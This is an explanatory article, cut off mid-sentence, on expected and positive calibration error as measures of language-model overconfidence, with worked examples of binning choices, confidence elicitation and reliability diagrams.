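# Expected and positive calibration error as measures of overconfidence in language models

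## What it means for a language model to be overconfident

Expected calibration error (ECE) and positive calibration error (PCE) measure the gap between a language model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. A user can get from it both an answer to a question and a probability that the answer is correct. ECE counts the gap whether that probability is too high or too low, while PCE counts it only when the probability is too high. ECE has been in use for more than a decade. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) named PCE in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* while studying reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers and tends to leave it very confident in its wrong ones.

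### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Accuracy is the share of answers in a set that are correct. Calibration is agreement between the two at every level of confidence: of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 0.8, 80% are right, and of those it gives at 0.3, 30% are right. In symbols, for every value c between 0 and 1,

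$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

The vertical bar reads "given that", so the left-hand side is the probability of being right among answers that carry the confidence c.

Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level, not just on average. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 0.9 confidence and half with 0.5, and gets 70% right in each half. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.7, but it is overconfident in the first half and underconfident in the second.

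No finite test can establish the condition exactly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that confidence is continuous, so one cannot compute the probability at each value from a limited number of answers. The usual solution is to group answers with similar confidence into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin.

Even a rough check of calibration needs many answers. A confidence of 0.7 is compatible with either a right or a wrong answer, and a calibrated model gets three in ten of its 0.7 answers wrong. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research on human judgement, give the example of a person who assigns 0.7 to a statement that proves false. That alone does not discredit the assessment, but if the same person assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements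 and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the assessments. A single answer can break the calibration condition only at the ends of the scale, as when an answer given with a confidence of exactly 1 is wrong.

A language model is overconfident on a given group of answers when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of a set of statements. That person is overconfident if 70% of the statements are true and underconfident if 95% are. A model can know little without being overconfident or underconfident, for example if it gets one question in ten right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.1.

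The words "in a stated group" are needed because the same person or model can be overconfident in one group of answers and underconfident in another. In a 1962 experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, Oskamp asked students and clinicians to judge from personality profiles whether a hospital patient was a psychiatric or a medical case. They were overconfident in general but underconfident on the easy profiles, where they got 87% right with a mean confidence of 83%.

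Overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others can cancel out in an average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built artificial data with three clusters, in which the confidences were correct, too high and too low respectively. At a confidence of 0.7, the success rates work out to about 0.70, 0.46 and 0.86. If the clusters are equally large, these average to 0.68, so the model appears almost calibrated to anyone who looks only at the confidence of its answers. They also tested twelve language models on four real benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found such mixtures to be common, though some models erred mostly in one direction on a given benchmark. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore describes how it behaves on a particular set of questions.

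### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows a model's calibration at different levels of confidence. To draw one, an evaluator sorts answers whose correctness is known into bins by confidence, then plots each bin's accuracy (vertical axis) against its mean confidence (horizontal axis). If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

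Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. For example, a bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6 lies 0.3 below the diagonal. ECE is the average absolute vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers.

The plain diagram does not show the weights, which are the share of answers in each bar. A bar at 0.4 that is far from the diagonal may represent only three answers, while the bar at 0.95 represents nearly all of them. Guo and colleagues therefore print a histogram of the confidences above each diagram, and Ma and colleagues shade the bars by the number of answers. This matters for language models because the confidences they state in words tend to cluster. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) shows that, on programming tasks, these confidences concentrate on a few values that right and wrong answers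 share.

Which points on a calibration plot indicate overconfidence depends on what the horizontal axis measures. For language models, the axis usually shows confidence in the chosen answer, so a point below the diagonal always indicates overconfidence. In the older literature, weather studies usually plot the probability of a fixed event, such as rain. On those plots, a point above the diagonal at the low end also indicates overconfidence. If it rains on a quarter of the days when a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1, the forecaster was too sure that it would stay dry. Lichtenstein and colleagues interpreted a set of 4,138 rain forecasts this way. The probabilities were too low at the low end and too high at the high end, so the forecasters were overconfident both about rain and about its absence.

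Ma and colleagues recently found overconfidence in language models of several families and sizes, using problems from two years of an American mathematics competition. In most bins of the models' reliability diagrams, accuracy was well below confidence. Every model had an ECE above 0.3, so its confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points on average, mostly because confidence was too high.

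### Calibrated but uninformative, informative but too sure

A calibrated model can still be of little use. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) gives the standard example of a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but useless to anyone who already knows the local climate. The forecasts lack discrimination, which is the extent to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the overall level of confidence.

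Two imaginary language models show the difference. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, all 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Model B, surer 50 | 0.99 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Model B, other 50 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.30 |

Model A is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 40 answers are wrong. Model B is overconfident in both halves, with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.60. Its confidence is still informative, because 35 of its 40 errors fall in the half where it is less confident. Someone who knew Model B's record could make it calibrated by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.85 with 0.30, and its confidence would remain informative. Relabeling can't make Model A's confidence informative, because it is the same for every answer.

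The practical cost of overconfidence appears when a user relies on the stated confidence to decide whether to check an answer. Let a check cost k and always catch an error, and let an error that slips through cost L. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p costs (1 − p)L on average, so checking pays when

$$p < 1 - \frac{k}{L}.$$

If an undetected error is five times as bad as having to check an answer, the user should check every answer whose probability of being right is below 0.8. The user can apply this rule to the model's stated confidence as long as that confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.

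With Model A, the user checks all 100 answers, for a loss of 100. With Model B, both confidences exceed 0.8, so the user checks nothing. The stated confidences imply about 8 errors, but there are 40, for a loss of 200. This is twice the loss with Model A, even though Model B's confidences are informative and Model A's are not. The user would have done better to ignore Model B's confidences and check everything. If they were corrected to 0.90 and 0.30, the user would check only the less confident half, for a loss of 50, and miss 5 errors in the other half, for a loss of 25. The total loss would be 75, the lowest of the three cases.

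Nearly all of the harm comes from the 0.85 group. The 0.99 answers are also overconfident, but the user would have accepted them even if the model had stated their true rate of 0.90. Underconfidence leads to needless checks, but under this rule it can never waste more than the effort of one check per answer. Overconfidence can lead the user to accept a wrong answer, and in medicine or law the harm from that may be many times greater than the effort of a check.

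Real systems follow rules of this sort. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, software built on language models routes answers by their stated confidence, so a confidently wrong answer passes through the filter meant to catch errors.

### From weather forecasts to language models

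Weather forecasters compared stated probabilities with outcomes long before computer scientists did. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had weighted by certainty. Those he had marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, and those he had marked "doubtful" came true 78.7% of the time. In 1965 the United States National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* points out that this programme has produced very large sets of forecasts to evaluate. Practice seems to have helped the forecasters. In American data from 1967 and 1968, their probabilities for the nearest period differed from the observed frequency of rain by only 0.03 on average.

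Psychologists were meanwhile scoring people's probability judgments in laboratories. Measures by Adams and Adams (1961) and Oskamp (1962) already used the absolute gap between stated probability and proportion correct, as ECE does. Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote of the measures available in 1976 that "none discriminate overconfidence from underconfidence", and also complained that nobody knew how the scores behaved in samples of limited size. The first complaint also applies to ECE, which drops the sign of each gap, and PCE is one way to address it.

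DeGroot and Fienberg formalized the comparison of forecasters. They defined a well-calibrated forecaster by the condition given above and added a second concept, refinement. Roughly speaking, the more refined of two calibrated forecasters spreads its forecasts further towards 0 and 1. DeGroot and Fienberg also proved that a broad class of scores, including the Brier score that meteorologists use, splits into one part that measures calibration and another that measures refinement.

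The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) comes from machine learning. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, defined the score with ten bins, for programs that predict whether an event will occur. Later papers usually cite their *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). Guo and colleagues attribute ECE to that paper, but Ma and colleagues attribute it to DeGroot and Fienberg. The 2014 formula compares the predicted probability of an event with how often the event occurs. Guo and colleagues applied the score to a network's confidence in whichever label it had chosen, and evaluations of language models use it this way.

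In their best-known result, LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. A 110-layer ResNet, a newer type of network, was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. This finding, along with the convenience of measuring calibration with a single number, helped to set off what *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) calls a surge of work on calibration. The finding concerned classifiers of the time and doesn't establish whether today's language models are overconfident.

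The early results on language models are also dated, and they are mixed. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found them poorly calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported good calibration for a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) when judging whether a proposed answer was true or false. In the same paper, models trained further on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened their probabilities largely fixed this.

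*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that later research has found the same contrast. After their initial training on large bodies of text, models are generally well calibrated in predicting the next word, but the later training that turns them into assistants significantly degrades this calibration. Asking a model to state its confidence in words gives better estimates than its internal probabilities in some studies, but the stated confidence tends to be too high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) proposed an extra training stage to reduce this overconfidence and reported gains in calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

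## Getting a confidence and a verdict for each answer

An evaluator computes ECE and PCE using only a confidence and a verdict for each answer. The verdict is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A language model has no single built-in confidence, so the evaluator has to choose how to get one, and the usual methods can give very different ECE and PCE scores for the same model.

### Probabilities of the words in the answer

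A language model assigns its probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can look up the probabilities of the option letters and take the highest as the confidence. Some probability also goes to tokens that are not option letters. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore rescaled the letters' probabilities so that they sum to 1:

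$$P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j},$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of letter i and T is the set of letters on offer. If A has a probability of 0.6 and the other letters have 0.2 between them, the rescaled confidence in A is 0.75.

This method requires the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Michael and colleagues could not get usable probabilities for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3. For GPT-4o they received probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they assigned 0 to any answer letter not among them.

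The method also works badly when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", it is almost certain to give C as its final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The token's probability mostly measures whether the final letter agrees with the preceding text. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence on equal terms, but concluded that this bias undermined the comparison.

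For longer answers, an evaluator can use the probability of the whole output, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\text{Conf}(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_i \mid q, y_{<i}).$$

Here q is the question, y<sub>i</sub> is the i-th token of the output y, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the question and all earlier tokens. The product shrinks as the output gets longer. If every token has probability 0.99, an output of 10 tokens has probability 0.90 and one of 300 tokens has probability 0.05. The product also depends on wording, because a model that is confident in a fact may divide its probability among many ways of expressing it.

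A common remedy for the length problem is to take the |y|-th root of the product, which gives a typical probability per token. The result no longer depends directly on length, but it measures how predictable the text is rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Ma and colleagues give the plain product as their formula, but their results suggest some adjustment for length. Before their training, Qwen3-8B solved 84.7% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.075. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 0.77, which is very high for a plain product over a worked solution of several hundred tokens.

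### Confidence that the model states

Verbalized confidence needs no access to the model's internal numbers, because the evaluator asks for it in the prompt and extracts it from the output. Ma and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 after the answer and gave 0.83 as an example. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked for a number from 0 to 100 and gave six worked examples, with confidences from 25 to 91. Such examples may influence the numbers a model gives, so they are part of the measurement.

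Some evaluators ask models to state their confidence in words instead of numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models chose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. "High" became 0.83 and "very high" became 1. If the researchers had chosen 0.95 for "very high" instead, a model that always used that phrase would have had a mean confidence 0.05 lower for the same output.

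The confidences that models state are mostly round numbers. On LifeEval, a set of questions about life expectancy, Michael and colleagues found that an average of 91.4% of the confidences stated by chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. If a model used all whole percentages equally often, the share would be about 21%. Individual models varied widely within both groups. The share was 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, and 48.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classed as a chat model. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities in the same study were multiples of 5%.

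Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a confidence by at most 0.025, so it cannot by itself explain an ECE of 0.3. The loss of detail matters more, because right and wrong answers end up sharing the same few values.

### The model's judgement of a proposed answer

An evaluator can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. This method, called P(True), works for free-text answers from any source because the model assesses the answer as a claim.

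The apparent source of the answer affects the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports an experiment with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each prompt contained a question and one of its four options. The option appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The researchers then obtained the model's confidence in that option in three ways. They found higher confidence in the assistant's version for every model and every way of asking:

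| Way of asking | Average increase in confidence | Smallest (any model) | Largest (any model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.070 | 0.312 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.015 | 0.354 |
| Words | 0.268 | 0.025 | 0.461 |

The answers were identical in the two versions, so the increase comes from where the answer appeared. But the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's own answer, and the model would probably not have chosen most of them. The effect could be larger or smaller for answers that a model really gives. ECE also rose, by an average of 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 for the three ways of asking. Part of this rise follows from the design, since three in four options were wrong and extra confidence in a wrong option usually adds to the error.

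In one of their tests, Michael and colleagues gave models ready-made answers, about half of them false, and told the models that these were their own earlier answers. This may have raised the models' confidence in the answers.

### How much the choice changes the score

The same paper on models' own responses gives ECE for four ways of obtaining confidence. These are the figures for the six models in their ordinary chat format:

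| Model | Option letter | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

For Qwen3 30B, ECE is almost five times as high with stated percentages as with letter probabilities. Part of the difference arises because the test scores the confidence in all four options, not just the chosen one. The probabilities of the four letters cannot add up to more than 1, so their mean cannot exceed 0.25, which is also the share of options that are correct. When the model judges each option separately, it can give 0.9 to all four, which would produce an ECE of 0.65. These figures are therefore not comparable with an ECE computed only on chosen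 answers.

Ma and colleagues scored chosen answers and also found a higher ECE with stated confidence than with output probabilities. For Qwen3-8B after standard reinforcement learning, ECE on MATH-500 was 0.054 from output probabilities and 0.105 from stated confidence. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is much harder, it was 0.370 and 0.515. Accuracy was also two to three percentage points lower in the runs with stated confidence, so the two methods did not score exactly the same answers. Michael and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models.

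### Agreement among repeated answers

The evaluator can also ask the model the same question many times and use the share of outputs that give the most common answer as the confidence. If 40 of 50 outputs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.8. With free text, the evaluator first has to decide which outputs mean the same thing.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a method called Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They collected 50 outputs per question, had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, and computed ECE in ten bins from the share of outputs in each group. Mistakenly merging different answers raises the confidence, and separating two wordings of the same answer lowers it.

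The simplest version picks the most common answer and measures its share in the same 50 outputs. This overstates agreement, because an answer can come first partly by luck. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one in 50 outputs will have a share of about 0.56 on average. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a held-out version, which picks the answer from 25 outputs and measures its share in the other 25. They averaged the result over ten random splits. In the example, this gives 0.5 on average. The held-out version can understate agreement on close questions, because the first 25 outputs may favour an answer that is not the model's most likely one.

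They tested five commercial models on three sets of open-ended questions. Held-out agreement had a lower ECE than the simple version in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. The differences between held-out agreement and stated confidence were much larger, and either could have the lower ECE. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.52 with stated confidence and 0.18 with held-out agreement. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.20 and 0.35. Held-out agreement had the lowest ECE in 12 combinations, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three.

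This does not make agreement the better measure of overconfidence, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times gets a confidence of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean agreement of 0.835 on SimpleQA but was right on only 48% of questions. Users also see a single reply, not the agreement among many. Someone who reads "95% sure" in that reply needs to know how often such replies are right, and only an ECE computed from stated confidence measures that. The comparison also put stated confidence at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues treated it as 1 whenever their program could not read it.

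### Deciding whether an answer is right

For multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. Free-text answers need a judge, now usually another language model. Chhikara had GPT-4o-mini sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. To check the model's grading, three people independently classified 100 answers, and the study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

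The choice of judge affects measured accuracy and therefore the calibration scores. When Llama 3 8B graded its own answers on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 9.3% and its ECE fell from 0.810 to 0.790. GPT-4o's scores changed less, with accuracy rising from 35.1% to 36.8% and ECE falling from 0.450 to 0.437. In general, a lenient judge makes an overconfident model look better calibrated. If every bin is overconfident and remains so, wrongly accepting 20 of 1,000 answers lowers both ECE and PCE by 0.02.

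The form of the question has a far larger effect. Chhikara also gave the models the SimpleQA questions with the right answer and three wrong ones to choose from. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. A calibration score for multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do if it had to produce the answers itself.

Some answers deserve partial credit. When a model gave its highest confidence to several options at once, Michael and colleagues divided the credit among them, so a two-way tie that included the right option earned 0.5. On LifeEval they replaced the verdict with the chance, taken from official life tables, that a person would die within the stated range of the model's guess. ECE and PCE still work with fractional verdicts if a bin's accuracy is its average credit, but the confidence has to refer to the same quantity as the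 verdict. If an incomplete proof earns half credit, a model may rightly give a low probability that the proof is fully correct, and scoring that probability against the half credit would make the model look underconfident.

### Refusals and unreadable outputs

Some outputs lack an answer, a confidence, or both. In Chhikara's SimpleQA test, the share of answers graded "not attempted" ranged from 4% to 33% across models, and the paper does not state whether the ECE calculation included them. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) attributes its missing values to outputs that ended too early and to confidences given in words instead of numbers.

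How the evaluator treats these cases can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions at a confidence of 0.9, gets 60 of them right, and refuses the other 20. If the evaluator leaves out the refusals, ECE is 0.15. If the evaluator counts them as wrong answers, ECE is 0.12 when they are given a confidence of 0 and 0.32 when they are given a confidence of 1. Leaving them out is reasonable if the score is meant to cover only the answers users receive, but the evaluator then has to report the share of refusals beside it.

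Exclusions can also change which questions remain. Michael and colleagues dropped unreadable outputs and 54 responses that hedged with phrases such as "maybe", then kept only the questions that every model had answered usably. This let them compare the models on the same questions, but it cut one true-or-false set from 3,270 questions to 2,503 and one set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. They did not measure the effect on ECE. If models fail to finish their answers mainly on hard questions, where overconfidence tends to be greatest, such exclusions make them look better calibrated than they are.

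### What to fix before computing a score

An evaluator should settle these points in advance and publish them with the score:

- the model version, the sampling settings and the limit on output length
- the full prompt, including any example confidences, whether reasoning comes before the answer, and whose message contains the answer when the model judges it
- the rule that turns the output into a number, such as rescaling, adjustment for length, values for verbal phrases, or the number of repeated samples
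- the judge, its instructions, its agreement with human graders, and the rule for ties and partial credit
- the treatment of refusals, hedged answers and unreadable outputs, with the number of each for every model

Rules made in advance can still miss cases. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before the study, but it had no procedure for responses that gave every option a confidence of 0, so they excluded those responses. If a study records the raw output, confidence, verdict and any reason for exclusion for every question, other researchers can recompute the scores under a different rule.

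## Computing expected calibration error

Once every answer has a confidence and a verdict, an evaluator can compute ECE in a spreadsheet. The usual procedure, as Guo and colleagues describe it, has six steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example ten intervals of width 0.1.
2. Put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
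4. Subtract one from the other and drop the sign.
5. Multiply the result by the bin's share of all answers.
6. Add up the products.

An empty bin has a share of 0 and adds nothing. In symbols,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where M is the number of bins, N is the number of answers, |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

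Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidences fall into four of the ten bins:

| Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap without sign | Share of answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
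| **100** | **0.80** | **70** | **0.70** | | **1.00** | **0.150** |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.150. The ECE can also be computed by counting answers. The 40 confidences in the highest bin add up to 38, so a calibrated model would get about 38 of those answers right. This model got 30 right, a difference of 8. The differences in the other bins are 1.5, 1 and 4.5, so the total is 15 answers in 100, or 0.150.

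### What a score of 0.150 means

An ECE of 0.150 means that the gap between a bin's average confidence and its accuracy is 15 percentage points on average, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. This is different from the error rate, which is 30% here. The gap also varies by bin, from 0.05 to 0.20 in the table.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that gets 70% of its answers right has an ECE of 0.15 whether it states a confidence of 0.85 or 0.55 on every question. The model in the table is underconfident in its two lower bins and overconfident in its two upper ones, and its ECE adds both kinds of error together. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%. A model that is always wrong and always certain gets the same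 score.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so some studies also report a signed number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and reported the mean gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, for selected models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, mostly because of overconfidence.

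The mean gap in the table is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so the model is overconfident on average. The mean gap is smaller than the ECE because the underconfident bins offset part of the overconfidence. The two have the same magnitude only when every bin's gap has the same sign.

The score also doesn't show where on the confidence scale the gaps occur. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) object in *Beyond ECE* that a gap of 0.05 counts the same at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95. At 0.55, this gap means 50 errors in 100 answers instead of the 45 that the confidence implies, while at 0.95 it means 10 instead of 5, twice as many. They propose measuring each gap relative to the error rate that the confidence implies. By that standard, the highest bin in the table is much worse than the others, with 10 errors where the stated confidence implies 2.

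### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Two evaluators can follow the six steps with the same data and get different scores, because the steps leave several choices open. In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) note that researchers have not agreed on how many bins to use or where to put them. Most use 10, 15 or 20 bins. Kängsepp and colleagues also prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", because the binned score only approximates the true average gap, and the error depends on the bins and the number of answers.

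Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, as in the example. To make equal-count bins, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into bins with the same number of answers. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, used bins of 100, and *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, used bins of 50. When a model gives most of its answers with a confidence above 0.9, equal-width bins put all of those answers into one bin, while equal-count bins divide them further.

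*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* compared how different calibration measures ranked ten models on each dataset. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. This favours equal-count bins for classifiers whose confidences vary continuously. The confidences that language models state in words pose a separate problem for binning, because many answers share the same value.

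Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with confidence 0.9, and gets 80 right. With equal-width bins, all the answers fall into one bin and ECE is 0.10. With equal-count bins of 50, which answers go in which bin can depend on their order in the file. If each bin contains 40 right answers, ECE is still 0.10. If the easier questions come first, and the first bin contains 50 right answers and the second 30, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.30 and ECE is 0.20. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping answers with the same confidence in the same bin, even if the bins then differ in size.

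### Values on a boundary and confidences of exactly 1

With ten equal-width bins, a confidence of 0.9 lies on the boundary between two of them. Guo and colleagues include the upper boundary in each bin, which puts 0.9 in the same bin as 0.85, while Kängsepp and colleagues include the lower boundary, which puts it in the same bin as 0.95. The choice matters mainly for stated confidences, because most of them are round numbers.

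Consider 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

If each bin includes its upper boundary, the first two rows share a bin. Their combined mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.875, so they contribute nothing to ECE, which is 0.04. If each bin includes its lower boundary, the last two rows share a bin and ECE is 0.12.

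Guo and colleagues' rule also assigns no bin to a confidence of exactly 0. This didn't affect their results, because a classifier's highest probability is always above 0. But a language model can state a confidence of 0, and a program that follows the rule literally would leave such answers out of the sum. A model that is always right at 0% confidence would then get a perfect score instead of the worst possible one.

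Rounding errors can also move values across a boundary. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 7 × 0.1 is slightly above 0.7, so a program that calculates its bin boundaries by multiplying may put a stated confidence of 0.7 in the bin below. Binning the confidences as whole percentages prevents this.

Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins for confidences below 1 and an eleventh for confidences of exactly 1, which separates out the answers a model gives with absolute certainty. Their formula includes each bin's upper boundary, but their diagrams include the lower one. Only the diagrams match their description of eleven bins, so recomputing their scores from the formula alone could give different results.

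Putting answers with a confidence of 1 in their own bin can raise ECE but never lower it, because overconfidence in one group can no longer cancel underconfidence in the other. Suppose the 40 answers in the highest bin of the 100-answer example consist of 20 with a confidence of 0.90, of which 19 are right, and 20 with a confidence of 1, of which 11 are right. The mean confidence and accuracy for all 40 are still 0.95 and 0.75. With an eleventh bin, the answers at 0.90 contribute 0.01 and those at 1 contribute 0.09, so the total ECE rises from 0.150 to 0.170.

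### The bin's mean or its midpoint

The formula compares the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence. Some evaluators use the bin's midpoint instead. This makes no difference in the 100-answer example because the means and midpoints coincide, but they can differ by up to half the width of a bin. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1 and gets 95% right, its ECE is 0.05 using the mean and 0 using the midpoint of the highest bin, 0.95.

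Reliability diagrams can mislead in the same way. Kängsepp and colleagues describe a bin from 0 to 0.1 with an accuracy of 0.08 and a mean confidence of 0.02, so the gap is 0.06. A reader who measured from the midpoint, 0.05, would see a gap of 0.03. A perfectly calibrated bin with a mean confidence of 0.08 would have a bar of the same height. *MedML*, a paper on predicting the severity of COVID-19 in children, describes perfect calibration in its diagram by the bin midpoints but computes ECE from the mean confidences.

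### The chosen answer or every option

On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can score confidence in the chosen answer alone or in every option. For 100 questions with four options each, the first method gives 100 pairs of confidence and verdict, and the second gives 400. Kängsepp and colleagues point out that the same formula applies to both, since each pair consists of a probability and whether an event happened. Papers therefore call both ECE.

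Suppose a model always puts 0.7 on its chosen option and 0.1 on each of the other three, and chooses correctly on 60 of the 100 questions. If we score only the chosen answers, its ECE is 0.10. If we score every option, the 100 confidences of 0.7 are still 0.10 too high but make up only a quarter of the pairs. The other 300 confidences are 0.1, and 40 of those options are correct, a rate of 0.133. The ECE is therefore ¼ × 0.10 + ¾ × 0.033 = 0.05, half the value for chosen answers alone.

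Scoring every option also hides the direction of the error, because the mean gap over all options is 0 whenever each question's confidences add up to 1 and exactly one option is correct. To find out whether a model is too sure of its answers, an evaluator has to score the chosen answers.

A published score should therefore come with a description such as "ECE on chosen answers, using bin means and ten equal-width bins that include their lower boundaries, with a confidence of 1 placed in the highest bin".

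### Maximum and root-mean-square calibration error

Two related scores use the same bins but combine the gaps differently. Maximum calibration error (MCE), which Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues defined alongside ECE, is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the 100-answer example, the maximum calibration error (MCE) is 0.20, from the highest bin. Guo and colleagues recommend MCE for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, MCE ignores how many answers a bin contains. If the model gave one more answer, with a confidence of 0.15, and it was correct, MCE would rise from 0.20 to 0.85, while ECE would rise only from 0.150 to 0.157.

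Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap, averages the squares with the same weights as ECE, and takes the square root:

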